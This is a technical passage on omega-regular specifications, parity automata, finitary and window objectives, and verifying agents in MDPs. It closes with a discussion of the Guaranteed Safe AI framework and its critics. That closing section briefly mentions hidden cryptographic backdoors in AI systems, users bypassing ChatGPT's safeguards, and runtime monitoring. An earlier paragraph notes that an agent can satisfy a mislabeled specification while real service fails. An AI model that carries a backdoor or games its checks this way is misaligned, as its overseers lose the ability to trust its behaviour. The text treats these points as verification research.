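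McNaughton solved this problem in 1966. In 1988 Safra found a construction that replaces the set of possible states with a tree of such sets. The tree has separate branches for choices that have passed through accepting states, so it can show whether the same line of choices keeps passing through them. The construction turns a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic automaton with a Rabin condition and 2^O(n log n) states, where O(n log n) means growth at most in proportion to n log n. Thomas gives Michel and Löding's proof that 2^O(n) states are not always enough for such a deterministic automaton.

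One can restate the result as a deterministic Muller automaton, which accepts a run if the set of states visited infinitely often is on its list of accepting sets. The second step converts this list into priorities using a "latest appearance record", which keeps all the states in order of their last visit, most recent first.

1. When the automaton visits a state, that state moves from its current position h to the front.
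2. The step gets priority 2h if the first h states in the new order form an accepting set, and 2h − 1 otherwise.
3. Suppose that the run visits exactly k states infinitely often. These eventually fill the first k positions, and no state from further back moves again.
4. The state at position k must move to the front sooner or later, which puts another of the k states at that position. Moves from position k therefore occur infinitely often.
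5. At each of these moves, the first k states are exactly those that the run visits infinitely often. The largest priority that occurs infinitely often is therefore 2k if their set is accepting and 2k − 1 if it is not.

The priorities thus satisfy the parity condition exactly when the Muller automaton accepts. This method uses the number of states but not the connections between them, so it often produces more copies of each state than necessary. Casares and colleagues analyse the automaton's cycles instead, and their parity automaton is the smallest obtainable from a given Muller automaton by duplicating states. The tools Spot and Owl both implement their construction.

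Conversely, every deterministic parity automaton defines an omega-regular set, because a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can simulate it. The Büchi automaton guesses an even priority and a step after which no larger priority occurs, then checks that the guessed priority occurs infinitely often.

Every omega-regular specification therefore has the form "all but finitely many bad events are trumped", provided that "events" can mean the states of an automaton. States are needed because whether something counts as bad can depend on the history. For the probe that checks the server at every second step, an outage is a violation at step 4 but harmless at step 5, so no fixed priority for "outage" would work. An automaton's states can record this history, but in a complicated specification the odd priorities may belong to states that an engineer would not recognise as describing anything bad.

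### The cost of translating a formula

An LTL formula of size n has a Büchi automaton with up to about 2ⁿ states, and making that automaton deterministic adds a second exponential. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives a translation with 2^(2^O(n)) states that avoids Safra's trees, and no translation can do fundamentally better in the worst case. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) states that 2^O(n) priorities are enough. With the constants hidden in the O set to 1, a formula of size 10 could lead to 2^1024 states, a number with 309 digits.

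The 2017 translation first builds a limit-deterministic automaton, which makes only finitely many guesses on any run and is deterministic after the last one. Following this step with a general method for removing the remaining guesses could cause a triple exponential blowup. The 2017 paper reduces this to a double exponential by removing redundant information from the states.

Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, extend this approach to formulas that can refer to the past, with operators such as "since". These formulas cannot express any more specifications than formulas without past operators, but they can be exponentially shorter. The resulting automata still have at most doubly exponentially many states. A verification program can build these states as it needs them, which is useful because it may have to visit only a small part of the automaton.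 Lidell and Piterman have not yet implemented the translation, so it remains open whether shorter formulas make up in practice for the extra work of handling the past.

These figures describe the worst case, and many common formulas are far cheaper. The response pattern needs two states.

### Why more priorities express more

The Büchi condition uses two priorities, and nondeterministic automata never need more. Deterministic automata can express new specifications with each additional priority. For example, a deterministic automaton needs five priorities to express the server's parity condition, which uses priorities 0 to 4.

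Any deterministic parity automaton that recognises the specification is finite, so it has a set of states S₄ that it cannot leave and in which it can get from every state to every other. If we allow only events of priority 3 or less, which rules out recoveries, the same reasoning gives a set S₃ inside S₄ that has both properties under this restriction. Excluding corruption as well gives a set S₂ inside S₃, and continuing in this way gives S₁ and finally S₀, where only normal operation is allowed.

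For each k from 0 to 4, some run visits all the states of S_k infinitely often, eventually visits no others, and contains every event of priority up to k infinitely often. The server's parity condition accepts this run exactly when k is even, so the largest priority that the automaton assigns within S_k must have the same parity as k. Each set contains the one before it, so this largest priority cannot fall as k grows. Because its parity changes each time k increases by one, it must rise each time, which requires five different priorities.

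The same argument works for any number of priorities, so no fixed number is enough for all omega-regular specifications. Casares and colleagues describe the resulting hierarchy and note that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the minimum number of priorities for a specification given as a deterministic parity automaton. This number measures how many levels of trumping the specification involves, which may be fewer than its author wrote down.

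### Rabin, Streett and Muller conditions

The literature uses several other acceptance conditions for deterministic automata. In the table, a state "recurs" if the run visits it infinitely often.

| Condition | What the designer supplies | A run is accepted if |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | a priority for each state | the largest recurring priority is even |
| Rabin | pairs of sets (A, B) | for at least one pair, some state in A recurs and no state in B does |
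| Streett | pairs of sets (A, B) | for every pair, if some state in A recurs, so does some state in B |
| Muller | a list of sets | the set of recurring states is on the list |

Every parity condition is also a Rabin condition and a Streett condition, and all three are special cases of the Muller condition. In Streett form, the server's parity condition has the pairs (outage; restored or recovered) and (corrupted; recovered), as in the LTL formula above. In Rabin form, it has the pairs (normal; outage or corrupted), (restored; corrupted) and (recovered; nothing).

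Negating a Rabin condition gives a Streett condition, and vice versa, but negating a parity condition gives another parity condition. *Checking History-Determinism is NP-hard for Parity Automata* (2023) notes that adding 1 to every priority is enough to negate a parity condition.

Fijalkow and Zimmermann point out that the requests and responses of a Streett condition are independent, whereas those of a parity condition form a hierarchy. Streett conditions can therefore express requirements that a ranking cannot. In the server model, loading the backup also brings the service back, so it makes sense for a recovery to trump an outage. If loading the backup restored only the data, the designer would want two separate pairs, (outage; restored) and (corrupted; recovered).

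No assignment of priorities to the five events expresses these two pairs. A run that alternates between outages and recoveries violates the first pair, and one that alternates between corruptions and restorations violates the second, so the larger priority in each run would have to be odd. The largest priority in a run that repeats all four events would then also be odd, yet that run satisfies both pairs. A deterministic parity automaton can still recognise the specification, but it needs extra states to remember the order of events.

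A practical reason to accept these extra states is that they may make it easier to guarantee a specification against an adversarial environment, which requires solving a two-player game. *Parameterized complexity of games with monotonically ordered ω-regular objectives* (2017) lists this problem as NP-complete for Rabin conditions, coNP-complete for Streett conditions and PSPACE-complete for general Muller conditions. For parity conditions it lies in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is easier. Casares and colleagues cite an algorithm for parity games whose running time is only slightly worse than polynomial, and they describe the existence of a polynomial algorithm as a major open question. Both players in a parity game can also play optimally without memory, so the agent can choose its actions based only on the current state of the game, which includes the state of the automaton.

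## How long a bad event may go untrumped

The parity condition does not limit the time between a bad event and the good event that trumps it. Suppose an agent ends the first outage after one step, the second after two and the nth after n steps, with one step of normal operation after each restoration. After 100 outages the server has been down for 5,050 of 5,250 steps, or 96% of the time, and this share keeps rising towards 100%. The run still satisfies the parity condition, and even the strict rule, because a restoration follows every outage.

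In *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) write that an elevator controller whose response time grows in this way from one call to the next would be "utterly unsatisfactory". They require that some bound on the response time exist, but they did not want to replace "eventually" with a fixed deadline, because the right number of steps depends on how finely the model divides time.

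### Finitary parity

The definition starts from the distance between a bad event and whatever trumps it. With larger priorities outranking smaller ones, the distance at step k is

- 0 if the priority at step k is even;
- the smallest j such that step k + j has a larger even priority, if the priority at step k is odd and such a j exists;
- ∞ otherwise.

A run satisfies finitary parity if the limit superior of these distances is finite. This means that, for some number b, only finitely many bad events go untrumped for more than b steps. The bound b can be arbitrarily large and may differ from run to run.

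The run "corrupted, restored, restored, …" satisfies the parity condition. It also satisfies finitary parity, because its distance is ∞ only at the first step and 0 afterwards. The agent that needs n steps for the nth outage produces the distances n, n − 1, …, 1 in its nth round. These distances have no finite limit superior, so the run violates finitary parity.

Finitary parity is not an omega-regular specification. If it were, the set of runs that satisfy the parity condition but violate finitary parity would also be omega-regular. That set is not empty, so it would contain a run that ends in a repeating loop. But if such a run satisfies the parity condition, the largest priority in the loop is even, and that priority follows each bad event in the loop within one loop length, so the run also satisfies finitary parity, which is a contradiction. Therefore no parity automaton can express the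 requirement that delays stay bounded, and checking it requires separate algorithms.

### An opponent who waits a little longer each time

In the growing-delay example, the agent itself was at fault. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an adversarial environment can force growing delays on an agent that does everything right. Their example is a game with four states. Translated to the server, and with the priorities reversed because they let the smallest one win, it looks like this:

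| State | Priority | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| outage | 1 | agent | ignored, repair under way |
| ignored | 1 | nobody | outage |
| repair under way | 0 | opponent | repair under way, repaired |
| repaired | 2 | nobody | outage |

The agent wins the parity game by always ordering a repair. If the opponent lets infinitely many repairs finish, priority 2 occurs infinitely often. If the opponent stalls one repair forever, only priority 0 occurs from then on, and the last outage is one of the finitely many exceptions that the parity condition allows.

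Under finitary parity, the opponent can win by finishing every repair but taking longer each time. Stalling forever still does not help it, for the same reason as before. In round k of the winning strategy, counting from 0, the opponent stays in "repair under way" for k extra steps and then moves to "repaired". The distances from the outages to their repairs are therefore 2, 3, 4 and so on, without bound. The agent could avoid these delays only by ignoring outages, and if it did so forever, the largest recurring priority would be 1 and it would still lose.

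To play this way, the opponent has to count the rounds, which takes infinite memory. An opponent with finite memory could not keep causing longer delays against an agent that always orders a repair. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent never needs memory, because if it can guarantee finitary parity at all, it can do so by looking only at the current state.

The example needs three priorities. With only priorities 0 and 1, nothing can trump a bad event, so both conditions require bad events to stop. With only priorities 1 and 2, an agent that can win the parity game can also guarantee a bound. Suppose it plays a winning memoryless strategy in a game with n states and sees no priority 2 for more than n steps. Some state must then have repeated, and the opponent could repeat that cycle forever. Every state on the cycle has priority 1, so the strategy would lose, contrary to assumption.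 The response pattern "a good event follows every bad one" has a deterministic automaton with only priorities 1 and 2. An agent that can guarantee the pattern against every opponent can therefore also guarantee a deadline equal to the number of combined states of the game and the automaton.

### Bounds make the parity problem easier

For a game with n states and m edges, Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm takes O(n²·m) time to find the states from which an agent can guarantee finitary parity. For ordinary parity games with d priorities, they cite the bounds O(n^⌊d/2⌋·m) and n^O(√n). With 1,000 states, 3,000 edges and ten priorities, and ignoring constant factors, the finitary bound is 3 × 10⁹ operations and the first ordinary bound is 3 × 10¹⁸.

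In 2017, *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues, lowered the general bound for ordinary parity games to O(n^(log d + 6)). This bound is quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the number of priorities d. It is lower than the older bound of n^⌊d/2⌋·m only from about 20 priorities upwards, so for many practical specifications the gain is theoretical. The paper also gives an algorithm that takes O(n⁵ + 2^(d log d + 6d)) time. The number of priorities does not affect the exponent of n in this bound, but the second term is already about 2⁹³ for ten priorities.

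Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time was still unsettled in October 2026. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) presented an O(n²·(n + m)) algorithm that repeatedly removes regions whose winner is certain until nothing is left. This would settle the question, but other researchers do not seem to have adopted the result. Eleven months later, *Lasso Games* (2026) described a simpler variant of parity games as solvable in polynomial time, but placed classical parity games only in NP and coNP.

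AI has so far led to more progress on neighbouring problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release, in the same month, of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results closest to theoretical computer science, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Such algorithms were already known for parity games but are new for mean-payoff and stochastic games.

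In November 2026 OpenAI also resolved a central question about linear programming, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the coefficients have. Combining it with Schewe's 2009 translation of parity games into linear programs does not give a polynomial algorithm for parity games, because the coefficients in those programs can have exponentially many digits, and a polynomial number of operations on such numbers can still take exponential time.

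Bounding the delay makes the problem harder when the pairs of bad and good events are independent. Suppose the designer wants (outage; restored) and (corrupted; recovered) as separate Streett pairs, each with bounded delays. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues takes O(n²·m·d·2^d) time for d pairs, which is exponential in d but hardly a concern for two pairs.

### Deadlines, costs and windows

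Finitary parity is one of several ways to limit delays. Papers use different names for these limits, and the limits differ in who chooses the bound, what it counts, and whether a few bad events may exceed it.

In the simplest variant, the designer sets a fixed deadline of λ steps, within which a larger even priority must follow each bad event. Bruyère, Hautem and Randour (2016), in *Window parity games*, call this the fixed parity-response objective. They define a direct version, which allows no exceptions, and another that allows finitely many. The direct version is a safety property, like the ten-step deadline for restoring service. Both versions are omega-regular, since an automaton can count up to λ.

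If the bound only has to exist, the direct version differs from finitary parity only when some bad event is never trumped. The direct version allows an outage that lasts a million steps, because the bound can be a million. It is therefore equivalent to the strict rule and finitary parity together.

Fijalkow and Zimmermann measure delay in costs instead of steps. Each transition has a cost, possibly zero, and the total cost between a bad event and the event that trumps it must stay bounded. For example, a designer could give outages a positive cost during office hours and zero cost overnight, so that the agent can take as long as it needs to repair the server at night. If every transition costs 1, the result is finitary parity. If every transition costs 0, the result is the ordinary parity condition, because only bad events that are never trumped count against the agent. Solving these games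 is therefore at least as hard as solving parity games. Fijalkow and Zimmermann show that it is not much harder, since the problem is in both NP and coNP. The agent again needs no memory.

Window parity changes how the clock works. A window opens at each step and closes as soon as the largest priority in it is even. The fixed version requires every window to close within λ steps, again with or without finitely many exceptions. The following events show how this differs from a deadline:

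outage, outage, corrupted, restored, normal, recovered

Every bad event here is trumped within a deadline of three steps. The restoration comes three steps after the first outage, and the recovery comes three steps after the corruption. But the window that opens with the first outage stays open for five steps, until the recovery, because it also contains the corruption, which a restoration cannot trump.

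Windows are stricter than deadlines of the same length, but only by a bounded factor. While a window is open, a more serious bad event can extend it, at most once for each odd priority. If every bad event meets a deadline of λ steps and there are r odd priorities, every window closes within r·λ steps, which is 2λ for the server. The two approaches are therefore equivalent when the specification only requires that some bound exist, as Bruyère and colleagues prove.

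Windows simplify the computation because an agent only has to track the oldest open one, whereas under separate deadlines it may have to track how long each of several pending bad events has waited. The step that closes the oldest window has a larger priority than every earlier step in it, so it also closes every window that opened in the meantime. The next table compares the problem of guaranteeing each requirement against an adversary, with finitely many exceptions allowed.

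| Requirement | Difficulty of deciding whether the agent can guarantee it | Memory the agent may need |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline of λ steps | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| Windows of λ steps | polynomial time | polynomial |
| Some bound on steps | polynomial time | none |
| Some bound on costs | in NP and coNP | none |

Bruyère and colleagues recommend fixed windows as a conservative approximation of parity games. If an agent can guarantee that windows close within λ steps, it also satisfies the parity condition, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the agent can guarantee this. If it cannot, it may still be able to win the parity game, as in the example with the stalling opponent.

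The weakness of requirements with a fixed λ is that λ counts the steps of one particular model. If an engineer refines the model by splitting each step into five, a deadline of ten steps becomes five times as strict. The refinement doesn't affect whether finitary parity holds, since five times a finite bound is still finite.

### What chance does to bounds

Suppose the agent always uses the plain restart, which ends an outage with probability 1/2 at each attempt. The mean wait for service is then 2 steps, and the probability that an outage lasts longer than b steps is (1/2)^b, which is 1/1024 for b = 10.

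Each step of normal operation leads to an outage with probability 1/100, so outages keep occurring. Their lengths are independent, and each exceeds b with the same positive probability. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many outages almost surely last longer than b steps. This is true for every b, so the limit superior of the distances is almost surely infinite. The policy satisfies the parity condition with probability 1 but finitary parity with probability 0.

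The difference takes a long time to show. An outage occurs on average once every 103 steps, with 100 steps of normal operation, two of outage and one of restoration. If a step lasts a minute, an outage longer than ten minutes occurs about every 73 days, one longer than 20 minutes about every 205 years, and one longer than 30 minutes about every 210,000 years. Finitary parity rejects the agent because of waits so rare that no real server will run long enough to encounter them.

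The agent cannot do better in this model by choosing its restarts differently either. If it forces only finitely many restarts, it relies on plain restarts from some point on, and the argument above applies. If it forces infinitely many, each corrupts the data with probability 1/10, so corruptions almost surely occur infinitely often. Each attempt to load the backup then fails with probability 1/5, so runs of failures of every length also almost surely occur infinitely often. The value of finitary parity is therefore 0, although the value of the parity condition is 1.

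The agent lacks a repair whose duration does not depend on chance. If it had a standby machine that takes over after exactly three steps, it could try three plain restarts and then switch, and no outage would last longer than six steps.

In *Life Is Random, Time Is Not*, Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2020) studied the general case of MDPs with window objectives. They analysed end components, the parts of an MDP where an agent can stay forever and keep visiting every state in that part. In an end component, the highest probability of satisfying a window objective that allows finitely many exceptions is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when the component contains a region where the agent can keep the windows short on every run, even if an adversary chose the random outcomes. In the whole MDP, the highest probability of satisfying the objective is therefore the highest probability of reaching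 such a region. For window parity, one can compute this probability in polynomial time, whether the designer fixes the window length or only requires that some bound exist.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn also combined chance with an adversary in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (2009). They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the states from which an agent can satisfy finitary parity almost surely. No such algorithm was then known for ordinary parity in these games. As in MDPs, requiring a bound makes the computation easier because it removes most of the benefit of randomness.

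### Which requirement suits an agent

The next table applies four criteria to three agents. The delay is the time from the start of an outage to the restoration, and an agent may miss the deadline only finitely many times.

| Agent | Parity | Finitary parity | Deadline of 10 steps | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends the nth outage after n steps | satisfied | violated | violated | grows without limit |
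| ends every outage after exactly 1,000 steps | satisfied | satisfied | violated | 1,000 |
| succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step | satisfied with probability 1 | violated with probability 1 | violated with probability 1 | 2 |

Most people would want the third agent, but finitary parity ranks the second higher. It is therefore a poor requirement for agents in a random world. It makes more sense where an adversary or the agent's own scheduling causes the delays, since growing delays are then a real defect and a bound may be achievable.

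A fixed deadline is appropriate when something outside the specification sets the number, such as a backup battery that lasts ten steps. An observer can also tell at once when the agent misses it. In a random world, though, the designer should usually apply the probability to the individual outage. The third agent meets the requirement "each outage ends within ten steps with probability at least 99.9%", but it will almost surely miss the ten-step deadline infinitely often.

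The average delay is easy to estimate from data, but it hides rare, very long outages. If 99 outages last one step each and the hundredth lasts 101 steps, the average is 2 steps, the same as for the third agent. But with that agent, the probability of waiting more than 100 steps is only (1/2)¹⁰⁰.

Even without a fixed bound, "eventually" makes long delays unlikely when the agent has finite memory, unlike the first agent, which needs infinite memory to count its outages. Suppose an agent with finite memory satisfies the parity condition almost surely in a finite MDP. The agent and the MDP together form a system with a finite number N of states. Once the run has settled into the states it will keep visiting, the largest priority among them is even, and the run reaches that priority from each of them within N steps with at least some probability q > 0. The probability that a bad event goes untrumped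 for more than k·N steps is then at most (1 − q)^k, so long delays become exponentially rare and the mean delay is at most N/q.

This guarantee is weak when q is small. If a restart works only once in 1,000 attempts, for example, the average outage lasts 1,000 steps. A designer who proves that an agent satisfies an "eventually" property should therefore also compute or measure how long the agent takes to satisfy it.

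## Checking an agent that sees the state of its world

If an MDP is finite and the agent sees its state, a computer can find the exact value of any omega-regular specification, together with a policy that attains it. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, explain the standard method using deterministic Rabin automata. The version for parity automata has three steps:

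1. Pair the model with a deterministic parity automaton for the specification.
2. Find the regions where the agent can stay forever and keep the largest recurring priority even.
3. Compute the highest probability of reaching one of these regions.

Suppose the server has to move from its old machine to one of two regions. The agent can migrate it directly or run a test, which sometimes triggers the move. Neither region has a backup. The agent can repair outages in region A, but data corruption keeps recurring in region B.

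| State | Priority | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | migrate | A normal 0.9, B normal 0.1 |
| start | 0 | test | start 0.5, A normal 0.3, B normal 0.2 |
| A normal | 0 | continue | A normal 0.99, A outage 0.01 |
| A outage | 1 | repair | A restored 0.5, A outage 0.5 |
| A outage | 1 | force | A restored 0.9, A corrupted 0.1 |
| A outage | 1 | wait | A outage 1 |
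| A restored | 2 | continue | A normal 1 |
| A corrupted | 3 | continue | A normal 1 |
| B normal | 0 | continue | B normal 0.99, B corrupted 0.01 |
| B corrupted | 3 | continue | B normal 1 |

The specification is the server's parity condition, so later good events must trump all but finitely many bad ones.

### Pairing the model with the automaton

Each state of the paired model, or product, is a pair (s, q) of a model state s and an automaton state q. When the agent takes action a in (s, q), chance picks the next model state t as before, and the automaton reads the event at t and moves accordingly. Let P(s, a, t) be the probability that action a leads from s to t, L(t) the event at t, and δ the automaton's transition function. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (t, q′) under action a is then

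P(s, a, t) if q′ = δ(q, L(t)), and 0 otherwise.

Each pair has the priority of its automaton state. Because the automaton is deterministic, every run of the model corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and the probabilities stay the same. A run of the model satisfies the specification exactly when the corresponding run of the product satisfies the parity condition.

For the server's parity condition, the automaton only needs to store the latest event, so the product looks like the table. The strict rule, which allows no exceptions, gives a larger product. Its automaton stores the most serious pending bad event, so "A normal" splits into one pair with nothing pending and one with a corruption pending. Since region A has no backup, no action leads from the pair with a corruption pending back to the pair with nothing pending. A single corruption in region A therefore means that the run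 violates the strict rule, though it can still satisfy the parity condition.

### End components

An end component consists of a set of states and, for each of them, at least one permitted action, such that

- no permitted action can lead out of the set, and
- the permitted actions can take the agent from every state in the set to every other.

The state "A outage" with the action "wait" is an end component. The states "A normal", "A outage" and "A restored" together form another, with the action "repair" during outages. The state "start" belongs to no end component, because both of its actions may move the server out of that state and it can never return.

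De Alfaro proved in 1997 that under any policy, even one with unlimited memory, the states and actions that occur infinitely often almost surely form an end component. To see why, suppose the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, and a can lead to t. Then t almost surely occurs infinitely often too, just as heads does in an endless series of coin tosses. The recurring actions therefore never lead out of the set of recurring states. They also connect these states, since the run keeps returning to each one and eventually uses only recurring actions.

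The largest recurring priority is therefore almost surely the largest priority in some end component. An end component is winning if its largest priority is even. A run that satisfies the parity condition almost surely reaches a winning end component, and an agent that has reached one can stay there and visit all its states infinitely often. So the value of the specification is the highest probability of reaching a winning end component.

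A model can have exponentially many end components, so the algorithm finds only the maximal ones. Two end components that share a state combine into a larger one, so the maximal end components are disjoint and there are at most as many of them as states. To find them, the algorithm splits the model into strongly connected parts, within which every state can reach every other. It then deletes every action that may lead out of its part and every state that has no actions left. It repeats the split and the deletions until nothing changes.

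If the largest priority in a maximal end component is even, the whole component is winning. If it is odd, any winning end component inside it must avoid the states with that priority, so the algorithm deletes those states and searches the rest for maximal end components again. Each round deletes at least one state, so the recursion ends quickly.

In the example, the four states of region A form a maximal end component whose largest priority is 3. Deleting "A corrupted" also rules out the action "force", which can lead to that state. The other three states still form an end component, and it is winning because its largest priority is 2. Region B also has largest priority 3, but deleting "B corrupted" leaves "B normal" without a safe action, so region B contains no winning end component.

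### The highest probability of getting there

Let x(s) be the highest probability of reaching a winning end component from state s. It is 1 inside such a component and 0 wherever no policy can reach one. For the other states,

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t),

where the sum runs over all next states t. These equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest. If "start" had a third action that left everything as it was, for instance, x(start) = 1 would also solve its equation, although no policy does that well. A linear program finds the smallest solution by minimising the sum of all x(s), with a constraint x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for each action.

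For "start" there are two constraints:

- migrate: x ≥ 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9
- test: x ≥ 0.5 · x + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 0, which simplifies to x ≥ 0.6

The value is the smallest x that meets both, which is 0.9, so the agent should migrate at once. Testing until the server moves gives 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.6. An agent that tests up to n times and then migrates gets 0.6 + 0.3 · (1/2)ⁿ, so every additional test lowers its chances.

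To satisfy the specification, an agent in region A must still choose to repair. If it waits during an outage, priority 1 recurs forever. If it always forces a restart, corruption almost surely occurs infinitely often, and nothing overrides it. An agent that migrates and then does either of these reaches region A with probability 0.9 but satisfies the specification with probability 0.

The agent never needs memory or randomness in the product. In each state on the way to a winning end component, it can take a fixed action that attains the maximum and makes progress. Inside the component, it can pick a state with the largest priority and always take an action that has some chance of bringing it closer to that state, so it almost surely visits that state infinitely often. The recursion produces disjoint components, so these choices never conflict.

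A policy that is memoryless on the product becomes a finite-memory policy in the original model, because the agent has to track the automaton's state. For example, if the specification allows at most three corruptions, the agent has to count them.

All three steps take polynomial time in the size of the product. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula, but Forejt and colleagues note that in practice both the formula and the automaton are much smaller than the model. The corresponding problem for parity games, where an adversary replaces chance, has no established polynomial-time algorithm. An adversary can steer the play towards odd priorities, whereas random choices eventually take every available transition.

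### Checking a given policy

The check is simpler if the agent already has a policy with finite memory. Combining the policy with the product gives a Markov chain, with no choices left to make. A run of this chain almost surely enters a strongly connected set of states that has no exit, and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the specification is the total probability of reaching the sets whose largest priority is even, which can be found by solving a system of linear equations. For an agent that tests until the server moves and then repairs every outage, the equation x = 0.5x + 0.3 gives a probability of 0.6.

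This also works for a neural network that picks an action from the current state alone. One can run the network once on every state, write down its choices, and check the resulting table. The method does not work directly for an agent whose decisions depend on an ever-growing record of the past, because no finite table describes such an agent.

When the policy is unknown, one can compute the lowest probability of satisfying the specification over all policies. This equals 1 minus the highest probability of violating the specification, and adding 1 to every priority negates the parity condition. In the example, the lowest probability is 0 because nothing in the model stops the agent from waiting.

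### Why the automaton must not guess

Nondeterministic Büchi automata are often smaller than deterministic parity automata, but if the product used one, the agent would have to choose the automaton's transitions, as well as its own actions, without knowing the future. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some series of transitions is accepting, even if choosing those transitions requires knowing the rest of the run.

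*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an automaton that accepts every sequence of the symbols a and b but has to guess each symbol in advance. If a fair coin picks the symbols, the probability of guessing the first n correctly is (1/2)ⁿ, so the automaton almost surely fails. The product would give a value of 0 for a specification that every run satisfies.

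Errors of this kind always make the probability too low. This gives a cautious estimate of how well an agent can do, but it understates the danger if one uses such an automaton to compute the highest probability of a violation.

Some of an automaton's guesses are harmless in an MDP. The automaton for FG normal has to guess when the last outage is over, and the agent can delay that guess until it has reached an end component with only normal operation. An adversary, however, could hold back one last outage until the automaton had guessed. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if it yields the correct value in every finite MDP. Deterministic automata qualify, as do suitably built limit-deterministic ones, which eventually stop guessing. Hahn and colleagues added a class that never has more than two transitions to choose from, and showed that an automaton is also good for MDPs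 if it accepts the same runs as a good one and can simulate it step by step.

### What the number depends on

The computation is exact for the model, but not necessarily for the server. Some errors in the model have little effect on the result. If migration really leads to region A with probability 0.89, the agent's chances are 0.89 instead of 0.9. If a repair succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, the value does not change.

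A missing transition is far worse. Suppose each step of normal operation in region A has a one-in-a-million chance of moving the server to region B. Region A then contains no winning end component, because the server almost surely ends up in region B, and the value drops from 0.9 to 0. At one step a minute, the move would take about two years of normal operation on average, so a year of observation could easily miss it.

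The check can also give the wrong result if events are labeled inaccurately. If the monitoring software reports "restored" whenever a test page loads, an agent can satisfy the specification while users still cannot log in. The algorithm cannot detect this because it checks only the labels.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to base AI safety in general on guarantees that hold relative to a model. In their framework, an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

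- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a probability bound, in a form others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

In the server example, the table is the world model, the parity automaton is the specification, and the three-step algorithm is the verifier. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, "safety" refers to the most important requirements on correct behaviour and does not have Alpern and Schneider's formal meaning, so a safety specification can contain liveness properties.

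They mainly argue that testing alone cannot rule out rare or hidden failures. A developer could give a system a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. Tests can also miss flaws that nobody planted. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. Tests also provide little evidence about the distant future, because the situations an AI system faces will change, partly through the use of AI.

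Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that this demands a lot of the world model. They require it to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. If feasible, it should do this by conservative over-approximation, which means allowing for more than can actually happen. In the server model, an engineer who cannot rule out a move from region A to region B would have to include it.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the open world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about initial conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly judges that some proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds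 supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Stronger theorem provers would not resolve either critic's objections, which are about the premises of the proofs.

Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the framework, which does not promise a failure rate of 0% and allows specifications that contain probabilities. The correction is fair, but the main difficulty remains, because a proof that the probability of harm is below 0.1% needs an accurate model just as much as a proof that harm is impossible.

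*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, replies to both critics. One commenter under that post asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Another rejected the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible, and added that runtime monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring would still have a point, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the world departs from that model.

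The critics' case is strongest where an AI system influences people or biology, since nobody has a model of either that comes close to what the framework requires. It is weaker for a controller in an engineered system with a limited number of states and known ways to fail, because engineers can list the possible transitions and are mainly uncertain about how likely each one is.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces each probability distribution over next states with a set of distributions. After the agent picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution from the set for that state and action, and the next state is drawn from it. The value is the highest probability the agent can guarantee, against every adversary, of satisfying the specification. Since the adversary can choose differently at each step, the guarantee also holds when the probabilities change over time, as long as the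 distributions stay within their sets.

Suppose each probability for "migrate" and "test" may differ from the estimate by up to 0.05. The worst distribution for "migrate" leads to region A with probability 0.85. For "test", the adversary lowers the probability of region A to 0.25 and raises that of region B to 0.25, so an agent that keeps testing reaches region A with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Migrating is still better, so the robust value is 0.85. But if nobody has tried migrating, and the probability that it leads to region A could be anywhere between 0.45 and 1, the agent should test, because testing guarantees 0.5 and migrating only 0.45.

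The choice of sets matters most when it determines which transitions are possible. If the set for "A normal" contains any distribution that can lead to region B, the adversary can use it at every step, and the robust value is 0. Likewise, if the set for "repair" includes a success probability of 0, the adversary can make every repair fail.

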